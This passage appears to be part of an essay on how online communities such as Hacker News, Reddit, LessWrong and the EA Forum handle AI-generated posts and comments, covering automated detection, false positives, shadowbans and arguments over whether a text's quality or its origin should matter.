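Reddit's communities can now automate some of this work. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes the Rules Hub, an optional tool that Reddit had tested in more than 700 communities by August. A language model judges whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule, and moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. A community that bans AI text could presumably apply the tool to that rule, but the difficulties of detection would remain.

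Review before publication protects authors only if it is quick or the site makes up for the delay. Under the usual Hacker News formula, a story released from review after six hours would score about a twelfth as much as a new story with the same votes. The site could avoid this by counting the story's age from the time of release.

Hacker News removes generated comments. In 2025, dang wrote that the site had never allowed them, even long before ChatGPT, but that he was reluctant to add a formal rule because the area was changing fast and the community was handling it well. By March 2026 he had changed his mind, and the new rule also covered AI-edited comments. He told users the rule was partly meant to protect people worried about their English. He had seen many of them use ChatGPT to fix a comment's grammar and then get flamed for sounding like a machine.

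BeetleB, a user who has models correct his typos, objected that people notice only the bad cases. If a model fixes two typos and leaves everything else alone, nobody can tell, so the comments that look generated may be a small minority of those a model has helped with. Dang relies on judgment in such borderline cases. He deliberately keeps the guidelines imprecise and says they need to be applied with caution.

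Software does some of the enforcement. In July, a user complained that thoughtful comments were being marked dead although they broke no guideline, and dang replied that the software had probably classified many of them as generated. Other users can vouch for a dead comment or email the moderators about it. One who does this, defrost, had seen two comments restored after emails, but dang had also told him that a comment he vouched for really was generated. These appeals depend on another user noticing the comment, since most readers never see dead comments.

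Linked articles were still exempt in July. When a user asked why, dang said he had no good answer yet, except that comments and articles are "two very different spheres". He also recalled generated articles that had led to quite good discussions, and said the aim was to have the most interesting threads. By that reasoning, a good discussion can justify keeping a generated article more easily than a generated comment.

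Restricting an account is the most severe response because it affects everything the person posts afterwards. ChrisMarshallNY wrote in the same thread that quoting a chatbot's answer, even to criticize it, can lead to a shadowban, and that this had happened to him. A shadowban hides a user's posts from others without telling the user. LessWrong's 2025 policy made an exception for members who quoted AI text to analyze it, if they labelled the quotation and said which model had produced it and how.

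Errors also accumulate over an account's lifetime. A blogger who submits 50 articles a year to a site whose detector has a 0.5% false positive rate has a 22% chance of at least one wrong mark that year. If the site waits for a second mark before acting, her chance of being restricted falls to 2.6%. Both figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If her natural style triggers the detector, it will keep marking her articles wrongly, so a moderator should read them before restricting her.

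Broad bans can also exclude people who have nothing to do with AI, even when no detector makes a mistake. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit community for free software, barred AI projects. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that they also added rules that shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English.

### Quality or origin

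People who want different responses often disagree about what is wrong with generated text. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a user's reply to the March rule, argues that rejecting a good comment because of its source is a fallacy. It calls the line at AI editing arbitrary, since people may use a thesaurus or have a friend proofread. If this is right, a site should act against bad articles and ignore who wrote them. One participant in levkk's thread drew that conclusion and suggested a "slop" tag instead of a "genai" tag.

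This view relies on voters to recognize a bad article. The EA Forum's moderators decided against leaving everything to votes because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but, on closer analysis, contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Anyone who votes on the title will miss that. The argument from quality therefore supports having moderators demote bad posts more than it supports doing nothing.

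Some writers say they couldn't take part without a model. supermatt called AI an accessibility tool, said he is open about using it, and expected that a flag would mainly help people who dismiss such articles without reading them. dang had argued in 2025 that non-native speakers nearly always do fine and that the site would be better off with what they originally wrote. Both can be right, because a few mistakes matter less in a three-sentence comment than in a long article. A site that accepts supermatt's argument should leave light editing unlabelled and let authors explain heavier use instead of removing their work.

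Detectors also can't identify who did the thinking behind a piece. Monica Hebert, a Substack writer quoted in Substack's follow-up, listed what a scan of her work would miss, including who told the story, rejected the first version and rewrote the ending. According to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*, the company concedes that the tool can't detect whether real care went into a piece. One EA Forum reader pointed out that the forum's rule on AI writing doesn't cover an author who repeats a model's faulty research in her own words. These are good reasons for a label to describe only the wording, and for a site not to treat a missing label as a sign of accuracy.

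People who object to generated text regardless of its quality often start with the work of checking it. A user called Springtime wrote in levkk's thread that when he notices signs of a model in a technical article, he has to ask whether the author understood and reviewed each claim or it came from the model unnoticed. Another user, baubino, thought this didn't matter, because whoever publishes a text is responsible for its mistakes. But that doesn't help a reader decide which sentences to trust while reading. An author can largely answer this objection by saying what she checked, so the objection supports a label, or LessWrong's demand that authors vouch for their text, more than it supports removal.

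One reviewer complained that nobody is there to discuss the work. When a user proposed pasting the article into a chatbot and questioning that, the reviewer replied that this would almost never reveal why the author didn't consider some alternative. The author's absence matters most when people submit their own work, because an ordinary link's author often never joins the discussion, even if she wrote every word. On Show HN, moderators could, without using a detector, check whether the maker answers questions about the project.

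Contact with other people is the reason some readers visit the site. One of them wrote on the EA Forum that votes can sort good research from bad but can't reveal whose words they are, and that he wants a person's name on a post to mean that the person wrote it. On this view, even a brilliant generated article is out of place, and a site has grounds to label it prominently or remove it. False positives are also especially harmful on this view, because a wrong removal shuts out the kind of person the rule was meant to make room for. In dang's opinion, the biggest threat to Hacker News was always that it would die from a lack of new users, rather than that its quality would collapse.
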